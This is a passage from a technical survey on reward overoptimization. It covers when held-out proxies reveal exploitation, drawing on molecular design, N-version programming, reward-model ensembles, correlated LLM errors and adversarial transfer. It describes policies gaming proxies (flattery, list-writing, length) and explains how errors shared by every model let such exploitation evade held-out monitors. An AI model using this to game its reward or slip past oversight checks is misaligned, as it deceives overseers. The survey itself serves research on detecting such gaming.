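The difference between the training score and the model control did not grow in this way, so the cause was the split in the data rather than the random seed. Each half had about 18 active EGFR molecules, so a forest probably learns little more than what its own 18 look like. A new molecule that resembles one of them gets many votes from that forest and few from the other.

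This could also explain, without exploitation, why the generated molecules resemble the first half of the data. For EGFR and DRD2, Langevin and colleagues found the same strong resemblance among the 5% of untouched molecules with the highest training scores.

### The tolerance-interval test

Optimization could still have widened the 0.3 gap among the top-scoring molecules. To check, Langevin and colleagues worked out which control scores to expect if the generators had only found more molecules like the unoptimized ones.

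1. Divide the range of training scores into 25 equal bins, and record the control scores of the untouched molecules in each bin.
2. At a given optimization step, take the training score of every molecule the generator has produced.
3. For each of those scores, draw ten control scores at random from the matching bin. Ordinary molecules with the same training scores would get control scores like these.
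4. Find the range that contains 95% of the draws. This is the *tolerance interval*.
5. Compare the generator's actual control scores with the interval. If they fall below it, the disagreement that existed before optimization cannot explain the gap.

Suppose unoptimized molecules with training scores near 0.55 have control scores that average 0.18, with 95% of them between 0.02 and 0.34. A generator produces molecules with training scores of 0.55 and control scores that average 0.15. The average gap of 0.40 is large, but unoptimized molecules with the same training score have an average gap of 0.37.

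This is the same idea as predicting the held-out score from its correlation with the training score, but it doesn't assume a normal distribution or a linear relationship. That matters here because the forests gave most molecules similar scores and differed mainly on the top-scoring ones, which a single correlation would hide.

In the rerun, the control scores did not fall below the tolerance interval on any dataset. Langevin and colleagues conclude that the disagreement between the classifiers is enough to explain the gap, but acknowledge that the generators may still have exploited errors.

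The test is also lenient, because the interval describes individual molecules while the curves compared with it are averages over many molecules. In the example, the control average could fall from 0.18 to 0.08 and still be inside the interval. Yet the average of 100 ordinary molecules would nearly always be within 0.02 of 0.18, so a fall to 0.08 would be strong evidence of exploitation. A better test would compare the average with the range expected for averages, and would allow for uncertainty in the baseline, which is large when the baseline comes from 84 molecules and their close variants.

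Another weakness is that the baseline ends at the highest training score among the untouched molecules. Exploitation is most likely once an optimizer goes beyond that score, where there are no untouched molecules to compare with.

The two groups also disagree about what counts as exploitation. For Renz and colleagues, a high training score that the controls don't share is a sign of it. Langevin and colleagues blame the generator only if its molecules get lower control scores than ordinary molecules with the same training score. But picking the top-scoring molecules from an ordinary catalog also selects for the proxy's errors. A chemist deciding what to synthesize should be equally doubtful of a molecule with a training score of 0.55 and a control score of 0.15 whether it came from a generator or a catalog. Langevin and colleagues' comparison shows only whether the generator made the problem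 worse than ordinary selection would have.

A gap that matches the baseline can even accompany real progress. Fewer than 5% of the EGFR molecules were active, so a control score near 0.2 is probably still well above a typical molecule's.

### Two tasks without a gap

Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks to test whether the gap would still appear if the classifiers agreed from the start.

The first used molecules tested against the enzyme ALDH1, from a collection whose curators had removed false positives. Langevin and colleagues selected 173 molecules with a common core structure. They matched 128 of these into 18 pairs of similar active molecules and 46 pairs of similar inactive ones, and split each pair between the two halves. They kept the remaining 45 for comparing the classifiers.

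The second task reused the JAK2 data with different forests. Each forest had 200 trees instead of 100, and each final branch had to contain at least three training molecules instead of one, so a tree's prediction could no longer come from a single molecule.

In both tasks, the classifiers gave similar scores to untouched molecules. When the same three generators optimized against the training proxy, the control scores stayed close to the training score. Optimizing against a classifier therefore does not always produce a gap, and data quality and classifier design both affect the gap.

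The missing gap is weaker evidence that exploitation was absent, because both repairs may have removed disagreement partly by making the two classifiers' errors more alike. Pairing similar molecules gave the classifiers nearly the same training data, so they were more likely to learn the same errors. Requiring larger branches is a form of regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* finds that fitting the training and evaluation models on separate samples does not rule out spurious gains if the models are regularized or cannot represent the truth.

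Renz and colleagues had started the generators from random ChEMBL molecules, which differ from the classifiers' training molecules. In the repaired tasks, Langevin and colleagues also changed this starting point, using the untouched molecules. Because they made both changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

Some of the generated molecules were poor even though all the scores agreed. On the ALDH1 task, the text-writing network produced molecules with repeated tetrazole rings (small rings made mostly of nitrogen) and long chains containing sulfur-sulfur bonds, and its JAK2 molecules had similar features. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that such molecules can be useless for drug discovery. They may still be active, so their strangeness does not prove that the classifiers were wrong about activity. But a drug also has to be stable and possible to make, and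 none of the classifiers had learned to predict either property. If the true objective is a usable drug, all three proxies shared an error that the gap could not reveal.

### Simulated assays with a known truth

Kajino and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the two studies had not led to a consensus. The studies' only evidence was classifiers' scores, which could not establish whether the generated molecules were active.

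Gendreau and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations*, replaced the laboratory with a simulator, a neural network that returns a value for any molecule on several imaginary assays. Treating these values as the truth, they labeled a small sample of molecules and fitted logistic regressions or random forests to the labels. They then optimized new molecules against these predictors, selected those predicted to meet the target, and looked up their true values in the simulator.

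Many of the selected molecules were false positives, even when the predictors had done very well in validation. Selection alone would produce some false positives, but Gendreau and colleagues also report that true scores stagnated or fell as predicted scores rose, which is overoptimization.

The problem was clearer when a molecule had to do well on two assays at once. No molecule in the initial sample met both targets, so the predictors had to score molecules unlike any they were trained on.

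This shows that an optimizer can do real harm in molecular design with ordinary predictors, including random forests like those in the dispute. It doesn't establish what happened in Renz and colleagues' runs, because the assays were imaginary and the training data were different. In Kajino and colleagues' simulation, however, optimization helped considerably even though the predictor overestimated the gain. A gap can therefore appear whether optimization helps or harms.

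The small, noisy datasets that Langevin and colleagues blame for the disagreement could also make exploitation more likely. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with language models, using a gold reward model as the ground truth. They trained proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without flipping a quarter of the labels. Overoptimization was more pronounced with noisy labels and more apparent with less data. So even if small datasets fully explain why two proxies disagreed at the start, developers still have reason to worry about exploitation later.

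Real measurements of the generated molecules would resolve the question, but making and testing them is slow. *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation* (Nahal, Menke and colleagues, 2024) uses chemists as a faster check. After each round of generation, an algorithm picks high-scoring molecules that would be especially informative, and a chemist accepts or rejects each predicted score and says how confident they are. Retraining the predictor on these verdicts brought its scores closer to the simulated truth, even when the feedback was noisy. For monitoring, a developer could keep some verdicts out of the retraining and use them to find out which proxy is right when two disagree.

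### Ruling out harmless causes

Several ordinary causes can produce a gap in any field, and each calls for its own baseline.

**Lucky scores.** When an optimizer selects outputs by their training scores, some of those scores are too high by luck, which can widen the gap without exploitation. The tolerance-interval test removes this effect by comparing the selected outputs with untouched outputs that have the same training score. Scoring the selected outputs again would not help, because a fixed proxy always gives the same output the same score.

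A gap can also come from luck in choosing a checkpoint. A company that compares 50 checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest average training score has probably picked one whose sample of answers happened to suit the training proxy. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the size of this effect when a system accepts only changes that appear to help. Suppose a change makes the system 1 point worse, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, with an average measured gain of 0.53 points in those cases, which is 1.53 points too high. To remove this luck, the company can have the chosen checkpoint answer fresh prompts and score the new answers with both proxies. A gap caused by luck will shrink on the new answers, but one caused by a learned habit will remain.

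Subtracting each proxy's starting average does not correct for one proxy giving more extreme scores than the other. The developer should also divide each proxy's scores by their standard deviation on the starting policy's outputs.

**A weaker held-out model.** Random noise in a held-out proxy averages out over many answers, so it does not create a gap by itself. But dividing by the standard deviation can turn the noise into a gap. Suppose the true value has variance 1, the training proxy's error has variance 0.5, and the two proxies share no error. If the held-out proxy's error also has variance 0.5, its rescaled score rises by 0.67 for each unit of the rescaled training score. If its error has variance 3, it rises by only 0.41, even though the training proxy is no worse. Too little training data can have a similar effect, because a model that has learned little often scores every output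 close to the average.

The remedy is to measure how the held-out score changes with the training score on untouched outputs, and to use that relationship to predict the held-out curve. This also handles differences in scale. To find out which proxy is right, the developer also needs true labels for some high-scoring untouched outputs. If about 55% of the molecules with a training score of 0.55 are active, the training proxy is accurate there and the data control is scoring them too low. Langevin and colleagues had too few active molecules to check this reliably.

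Proxies may also disagree because the monitoring inputs differ from those the developer used to compare them, as with Bai and colleagues' prompt shift and Renz and colleagues' random starting molecules. To check for this, the developer can run the original, unoptimized chatbot or generator on the same inputs and score its outputs with both proxies. Any gap between those scores cannot come from optimization. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, recommends such a comparison for molecules, along with comparisons to known active molecules and to decoys, which are presumed inactive. Decoys need to resemble the active molecules in simple properties such as size. Otherwise, even a poor predictor can tell them apart and will look reliable.

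Optimization itself also moves the proxies' inputs away from their training data. In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) tracked this shift by scoring each generated molecule's similarity to the closest one in the training data, from 0 to 1. When they optimized three properties of potential EGFR drugs without any restriction, the predicted properties improved, but the molecules became very unlike both the training data and known EGFR drugs.

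In another run, a molecule earned no reward unless its similarity to each property's training data exceeded a threshold. The thresholds were 0.66 for activity, 0.55 for stability in the body and 0.43 for passing through membranes. The predicted properties still improved, and the molecules kept a structure typical of known EGFR drugs. The designs included an approved drug, even though Yoshizawa and colleagues had removed the approved EGFR drugs from the training data.

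A developer might therefore also match the baseline on similarity, comparing each generated molecule with untouched ones that have the same training score and are equally far from the training data. That would show whether the gap is larger than unfamiliar molecules normally produce. But a generator finds a predictor's errors partly by moving to unfamiliar molecules, so this baseline could hide some of the exploitation the developer is looking for. It is safer to plot the gap with and without the adjustment, and to have chemists examine the molecules if the two curves lead to different conclusions.

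## How independent are models that share data, architecture or pretraining?

Software engineers studied this question long before reward models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority output. The method assumes that teams working separately make different mistakes, and monitoring with a held-out proxy relies on the same assumption about models.

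### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why working separately is not enough. Imagine all the programs that different programmers might write from one specification, and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them that fail on input $x$. Call this the input's difficulty. If we pick two of the programs at random and run both on the same random input, the probability that both fail is

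$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{var}(\theta)$$

If the programs failed independently, the probability would equal the first term alone. The second term, the variance of difficulty, is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult.

Suppose that on one input in ten, half of all programs fail, and on the other nine, none do. The average program then fails on 5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two randomly chosen programs would both fail on 0.25% of inputs, but in this case they both fail on 2.5%, ten times as often.

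Optimization selects for answers that the training proxy overrates, so a developer monitoring it needs to know instead how often the held-out proxy overrates the same answers. In the example, the second program fails on half of the inputs on which the first fails (2.5% divided by 5%). A held-out proxy with errors like these would look 95% accurate on ordinary answers but miss half of the exploits.

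Even when programs rarely fail, shared failures can make a majority vote much less reliable than it would be if failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen. If more than half of all programs fail on some input, adding programs makes a wrong majority on that input more likely. The same would apply to a panel of reward models if most of the models that a training procedure can produce overrate the same kind of answer.

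### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Engineers were already relying on it. For instance, the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 compared the outputs of two programs and disconnected if they differed too much. If both programs had made the same mistake, the controls would not have disconnected. This setup is very similar to monitoring with a held-out proxy.

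Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

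Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. Eight programs failed on each of two inputs. One of the California programs failed on all 323 inputs where one of the Virginia programs failed.

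Some of the shared mistakes were misconceptions about geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, because the rest of their code differed. The first program failed every time the second did. So two models can share a misconception and still disagree on many of the inputs it affects, which gives a monitor some chance of noticing the misconception.

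About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest several possible reasons, including that compilers and tests catch the mistakes peculiar to one programmer but leave those that many people make. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Something similar could happen to reward models, because discarding those that do badly on ordinary comparisons removes the errors that those comparisons expose and leaves the rest.

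Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the experiment, AI has made it cheap to repeat.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to 23 combinations of AI agent system and language model, and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more of them failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

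Changing the programming language did little to prevent shared failures. Shape of Code counts 426 inputs on which at least two Pascal programs failed together, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Since there were 429 such inputs overall, at least 416 of them caused two or more programs to fail in every language.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The human comparisons that reward models learn from are a similar common source of error.

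Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 when three programs voted. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit of voting remains when failures are correlated. They had 12 language models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

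### Reward models that start from one pretrained model

Two reward models usually have much more in common than two programs written from one specification. To make a reward model, a developer typically takes a pretrained language model, replaces its final layer with one that outputs a score, and fine-tunes it on human comparisons. Two reward models made from the same pretrained model start out identical except for that layer.

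Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested how well disagreement within such a group predicts error. They trained a reward model on all their human comparisons of summaries and treated its predictions as the truth, much as Gao and colleagues later did with their gold model. Then they trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was about 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members. Even that accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the errors.

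Varying the data made little difference. In some ensembles, each member ignored a random half of the comparisons and counted the other half double. The correlation was usually slightly higher than when every member saw all the comparisons, but not significantly. This is discouraging for the common practice of splitting the comparisons to make a held-out proxy. However, the test differed from that practice because the members' halves overlapped, unlike those of Bai and colleagues, and nobody optimized a policy against these ensembles.

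Gleave and Irving suspect that shared pretraining is the cause. Each reward model stays close to the pretrained model, so fine-tuning needs relatively few comparisons, but the ensemble's members also stay close to one another.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic about sharing in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*. They trained chatbots against a single reward model, three separate reward models, or one reward model with three final layers. When there were three scores, they used the lowest as the reward. Judged by a larger gold model's scores, the model with three final layers limited overoptimization about as well as three separate models, and better than the single reward model. They think the weak correlation that Gleave and Irving found may be specific to summarization.

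But their result also fits Gleave and Irving's explanation. The reward models all started from the same OPT language model. If three separately fine-tuned copies are no better than one copy with three final layers, fine-tuning the copies separately probably added little diversity. The two papers also measured different things. An ensemble can improve the reward even if its disagreement doesn't predict its errors well.

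Some recent ensembles share even more. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps the pretrained model's weights fixed and trains several small networks on its output, which saves a lot of computation. Every network receives the same list of numbers describing an answer. If those numbers do not reflect whether a quotation is genuine, none of the networks can penalize a fake one. The three dynamics models that all missed the slippery floor had the same problem because they relied on one fixed image network.

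### Five pretraining runs instead of one

If shared pretraining is the problem, one remedy is to pretrain several models separately, as Gleave and Irving recommended. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial weights and the sample of text they saw.

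They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each of three tasks, again changing only the seed. This gave the 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and writing summaries consistent with their source.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% for summaries, 69.2% for conversations and 91.3% for consistency. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much pretraining mattered under best-of-$n$ selection by comparing the selected answer's average score from three sources: the reward model that selected it, models with the same pretraining, and models with different pretraining. The three averages were identical at $n = 1$ and rose at different rates as $n$ increased. The table gives the resulting score gaps for the best of 64 summaries and the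 best of 32 conversation replies.

| Task | Parameters | Gap, same pretraining | Gap, different pretraining | First gap as share of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 0.08 | 0.28 | 27% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 0.16 | 0.56 | 29% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 0.25 | 0.53 | 47% |
| Conversations | 220 million | 0.13 | 0.36 | 36% |
| Conversations | 770 million | 0.16 | 0.33 | 48% |
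| Conversations | 3 billion | 0.20 | 0.33 | 59% |

A held-out proxy with the same pretraining would therefore have exposed only a quarter to three fifths as much exaggeration as one with different pretraining. In the model $V + S + e$, an error from a pretraining run is part of the shared error $S$ if both reward models come from that run, and part of $e$ if they come from different runs.

Even the gap between models with different pretraining probably understates the exaggeration. All 25 models had the same architecture, learned from the same comparisons and drew their pretraining text from the same collection, so neither column includes errors from those sources.

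The reward models often disagreed about which answer was best. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they had the same pretraining and 40% if they did not, compared with 6% for random choice.

Pretraining also affected how much the reward models' rankings diverged during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues had the policy write five summaries of each post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining.

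Eisenstein and colleagues argue that Bai and colleagues may have understated exploitation in Anthropic's split-data runs, because both reward models had the same pretraining data. It is hard to tell by how much, because the shares in the table come from reward models trained on identical comparisons, while Bai and colleagues trained each reward model on different comparisons.

#### Better ensembles, and a stricter evaluator

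Ensembles also performed better when their members had different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often a larger reward model, T5-XXL, scored the selected summary above one from the starting policy. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and best-of-64 selection, the rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for the average of five with the same pretraining, and 90.0% for the average of five with different pretraining.

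In reinforcement learning, the difference was sometimes larger. With 770-million-parameter reward models and the weakest KL penalty, the summaries scored 1.43, 1.56 and 2.04 respectively with the evaluator. But on the consistency task, different pretraining brought little extra benefit. Eisenstein and colleagues think this is because every reward model favored the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

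The T5-XXL evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it was checking, so Eisenstein and colleagues added another judge, PaLM-2-Large. This general language model had not been trained on those comparisons and chose the better of two answers. Its choices revealed more exploitation, with the policy's win rate falling at high KL divergence. They conclude that an evaluator can overestimate a policy if it was fine-tuned on the same preference data as the reward. PaLM-2 also had a different architecture and pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

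#### What all the reward models got wrong

Five exploits survived even in the ensembles with different pretraining. In the conversation data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning with three of the five individual reward models, or with the average of all five, about half of the policy's answers were lists.

Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and optimization made these preferences extreme. The policies trained for consistency instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict its source, but it is also less useful.

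A held-out proxy from a sixth pretraining run would probably have rewarded the same habits. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble can estimate its uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in its data, but that its members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from that data.

### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

Few developers can afford five pretraining runs, but many can use a model that another company has pretrained. Developers who train policies against verifiers often already do.

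*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of language models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. Using only these questions kept a pair from looking similar merely because both models were accurate. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

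On Helm, two models from the same company gave matching wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two equally accurate models from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers matched about 13 points more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company raised the match rate by about 7 points and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8.

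Company names can also be a misleading guide to whether models are independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

Some of this agreement may not come from shared training. Certain wrong options are more tempting than others, even to people, so models trained independently would also agree more often than if they chose at random. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and two models that both give the right answer to such a question are counted as making the same error. This would inflate the figures most for accurate models, which make fewer real errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 gave the same wrong answer to one of these questions, and 36 did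 so on six others. Someone would have to check such questions by hand to know whether the models or the key were wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability expected if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. A $\kappa$ of 0 means no more agreement than chance. With ten options, two models that are each right 60% of the time would agree on about 38% of questions by chance ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2/9$). If they actually agree on 60%, $\kappa$ is 0.36.

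Goel and colleagues measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were, comparing only models of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, they found that even using Mamba, an architecture quite unlike the transformers that most developers use, may not be enough to make the mistakes more diverse.

Goel and colleagues also tested how similarity between models affects grading, the task a held-out verifier performs. Nine judge models marked answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the accuracy of the model being graded. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice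 versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern and explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. A held-out verifier should therefore differ from the chatbot as well as from the training proxy. Otherwise, it may overrate the chatbot's mistakes even before optimization begins.

Newer models still make correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, which is worse than the best single model (90.5%). If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right on about 98% of questions.

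### Which differences buy the most independence?

These experiments used different tasks and measures, so combining their results into one ranking takes some judgment. The evidence suggests the following order, from least to most independent.

1. A new fine-tuning seed buys the least. The reward models then share their pretraining, their comparisons and their architecture, and Eisenstein and colleagues show how much of the exaggeration such a check misses.
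2. A random split of the comparisons added no significant benefit in Gleave and Irving's ensembles. It made a large difference to Langevin and colleagues' random forests, but those had no pretraining and very few active molecules to learn from.
3. A different architecture seems to help somewhat on the Hugging Face leaderboard. However, models with the same architecture often come from the same pretrained model too, so the architecture itself may deserve little of the credit. The Mamba result points the same way.
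4. A new pretraining seed made the score gap between 1.7 and 3.7 times as large as a new fine-tuning seed alone did.
5. A different developer usually means different pretraining data, a different seed and often a different architecture, so it should buy at least as much as a new pretraining seed. Even so, models from different developers share many of their wrong answers.
6. A different source of labels is the only change on this list that can expose errors in the comparisons themselves. PaLM-2 found exploitation that an evaluator trained on the same comparisons had missed. Among image scorers, PickScore did not consistently rise with HPS, although both started from CLIP, and their preference data were different.

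It is uncertain whether changing the data split or the architecture makes models more independent, and the evidence for using a different source of labels comes from only a few comparisons, none of which changed the labels alone. But a company can combine several differences by taking another developer's pretrained model, preferably one unrelated to its own chatbot, and fine-tuning it on preference data that it collected from different raters with different instructions. This costs far less than a new pretraining run and probably removes more of the shared error.

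## Can an optimizer exploit errors that every model shares?

A shared error can defeat a held-out proxy only if the error exists and the optimizer reaches it. The experiments on independence leave little doubt that such errors exist, even between models from different companies. It is less clear that an optimizer will reach them, because its only signal is the training proxy's score. That signal doesn't distinguish shared errors from model-specific ones, so the optimizer exploits whichever errors raise the score most easily.

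A chatbot trained with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ can exploit an error more easily if the error adds a lot to the score or if the starting chatbot already writes that kind of answer fairly often. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{R_1/\lambda}$ and then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose 1% of the starting chatbot's answers flatter the user, and every proxy overrates flattery by 2 points. Another 0.1% contain an odd phrase that only the training proxy overrates, by 3 points. If all answers are otherwise equally good, the best policy looks like this.

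| | Start | Weak optimization (λ = 1) | Strong optimization (λ = 0.25) | Strong, with the odd phrase repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers | 1% | 7% | 15% | 97% |
| Answers with the odd phrase | 0.1% | 2% | 84% | under 0.1% |
| Score gap | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

Under weak optimization, the optimizer exploits the shared error more, because flattery is more common than the odd phrase to begin with. Under strong optimization, it favors the odd phrase, which earns a larger bonus, and a wide gap between the training and held-out proxies reveals the exploitation. The developer then repairs the training proxy so that it no longer overrates the odd phrase. Nearly every answer becomes flattering and the gap disappears, so the repair seems to have worked. Averaging several proxies into the reward would have much the same effect, which may be why list-writing persisted with Eisenstein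 and colleagues' ensembles.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a similar shift. When developers correct a reward model's bias toward long answers, optimization moves to other features that correlate with quality in the data, most likely flattery and expressed confidence.

### Images that fool more than one network

Researchers found this problem in image classifiers years before they trained chatbots with reward models. An *adversarial example* is an input constructed to make a model give a wrong answer. It *transfers* if it also causes errors in a model that wasn't used to construct it. A held-out proxy is in the same position as that second model, since the optimizer doesn't use its scores.

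*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to produce images, repeatedly mutating them and keeping those that a network classified most confidently. People could not recognize the resulting patterns, but the network often classified them as objects such as a starfish or a baseball with over 99% confidence. The paper then tested the images on a second network. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) instead altered pictures of handwritten digits. It divided the training pictures into five separate sets and trained models on each, much as Bai and colleagues later split their human comparisons.

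| Inputs | Model they were meant to fool | Model tested | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bred images | Neural network | Same architecture, new seed | 64% |
| Bred images | Neural network | Different architecture | 17–21% |
| Altered digits | Neural network | Neural network, separate data | at least 49% |
| Altered digits | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, separate data | over 94% |
| Altered digits | Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87% |
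| Altered digits | Logistic regression | Majority vote of five techniques | 44% |

For the bred images, transfer means that both networks gave the same label out of 1,000, so even 17% is far above chance. For the digits, any wrong answer counts as transfer, which is easier to achieve. The models clearly shared weaknesses even though they were trained on separate data.

When two networks with the same architecture gave an evolved image the same label, the network used to evolve the image was more confident 97% of the time. Models that share an error can therefore still differ slightly in confidence, because the optimizer also fits details specific to the model it is optimizing against.

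Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images to maximize the average confidence of three networks with different architectures, so an image that fooled only one of them could not score well. This made exploitation harder. The median confidence over all categories was 65% after 4,000 generations, compared with 88% for a single network after 5,000. But the algorithm still found images that averaged at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 categories.

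Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the size of the shared region. They counted the perpendicular directions in which they could alter an image of a digit to fool a network. For one pair of simple networks, an average of 44 directions fooled the network they attacked, and 25 of those also fooled the other. For a pair of convolutional networks, which are better suited to images, the counts were 15 and 2.

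The transfer rate also depended on the search method. Altering the digit in a single step along the network's gradient gave a transfer rate of 95%, while a more exact method, which searched only the small region where the network behaves linearly, gave 17%. So two optimizers working against the same kind of proxy can differ greatly in how often they find errors that another model shares.

Other experiments found changes that reduce transfer. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), attacks on one VGG network from another succeeded more than 90% of the time, nearly twice as often as attacks from other designs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found less transfer between networks trained on strong adversarial examples, and even less when those networks were larger. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, a weaker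 form of this training did not help much, because it moved the networks' decision boundaries further apart but not far enough to stop the attacks from crossing both.

### Features that really do predict

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain why separately trained networks have the same weaknesses. They altered each image in a dataset slightly so that a trained network mistook it for another category, then labeled the image with that category. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labeled ones.

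The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help classify ordinary images, even though people don't notice them. Ilyas and colleagues call these non-robust features, because they predict well but a small change to the image can reverse them. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, and an input that manipulates these shared features fools both. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't account for every adversarial example, since another researcher has constructed some that don't use such features.

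Gao and colleagues' example of a reward model that learns to favor longer responses fits this account. Length helps predict which response is preferred in the training comparisons, so fitting those comparisons more accurately would not remove the model's preference for length.

However, attacks do not always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then added two pixels to each picture, with the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear model cannot use this clue, but the quadratic model came to rely on it. Both models were still vulnerable to attacks, but attacks on one no longer worked on the other. This suggests choosing a held-out proxy that relies on different evidence from the training proxy, even if both receive the same input.

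### Faults that reward models and judges have in common

Reward models and language-model judges share several known faults. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models and three commercial judges on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They also collected human judgments on 100 pairs per feature.

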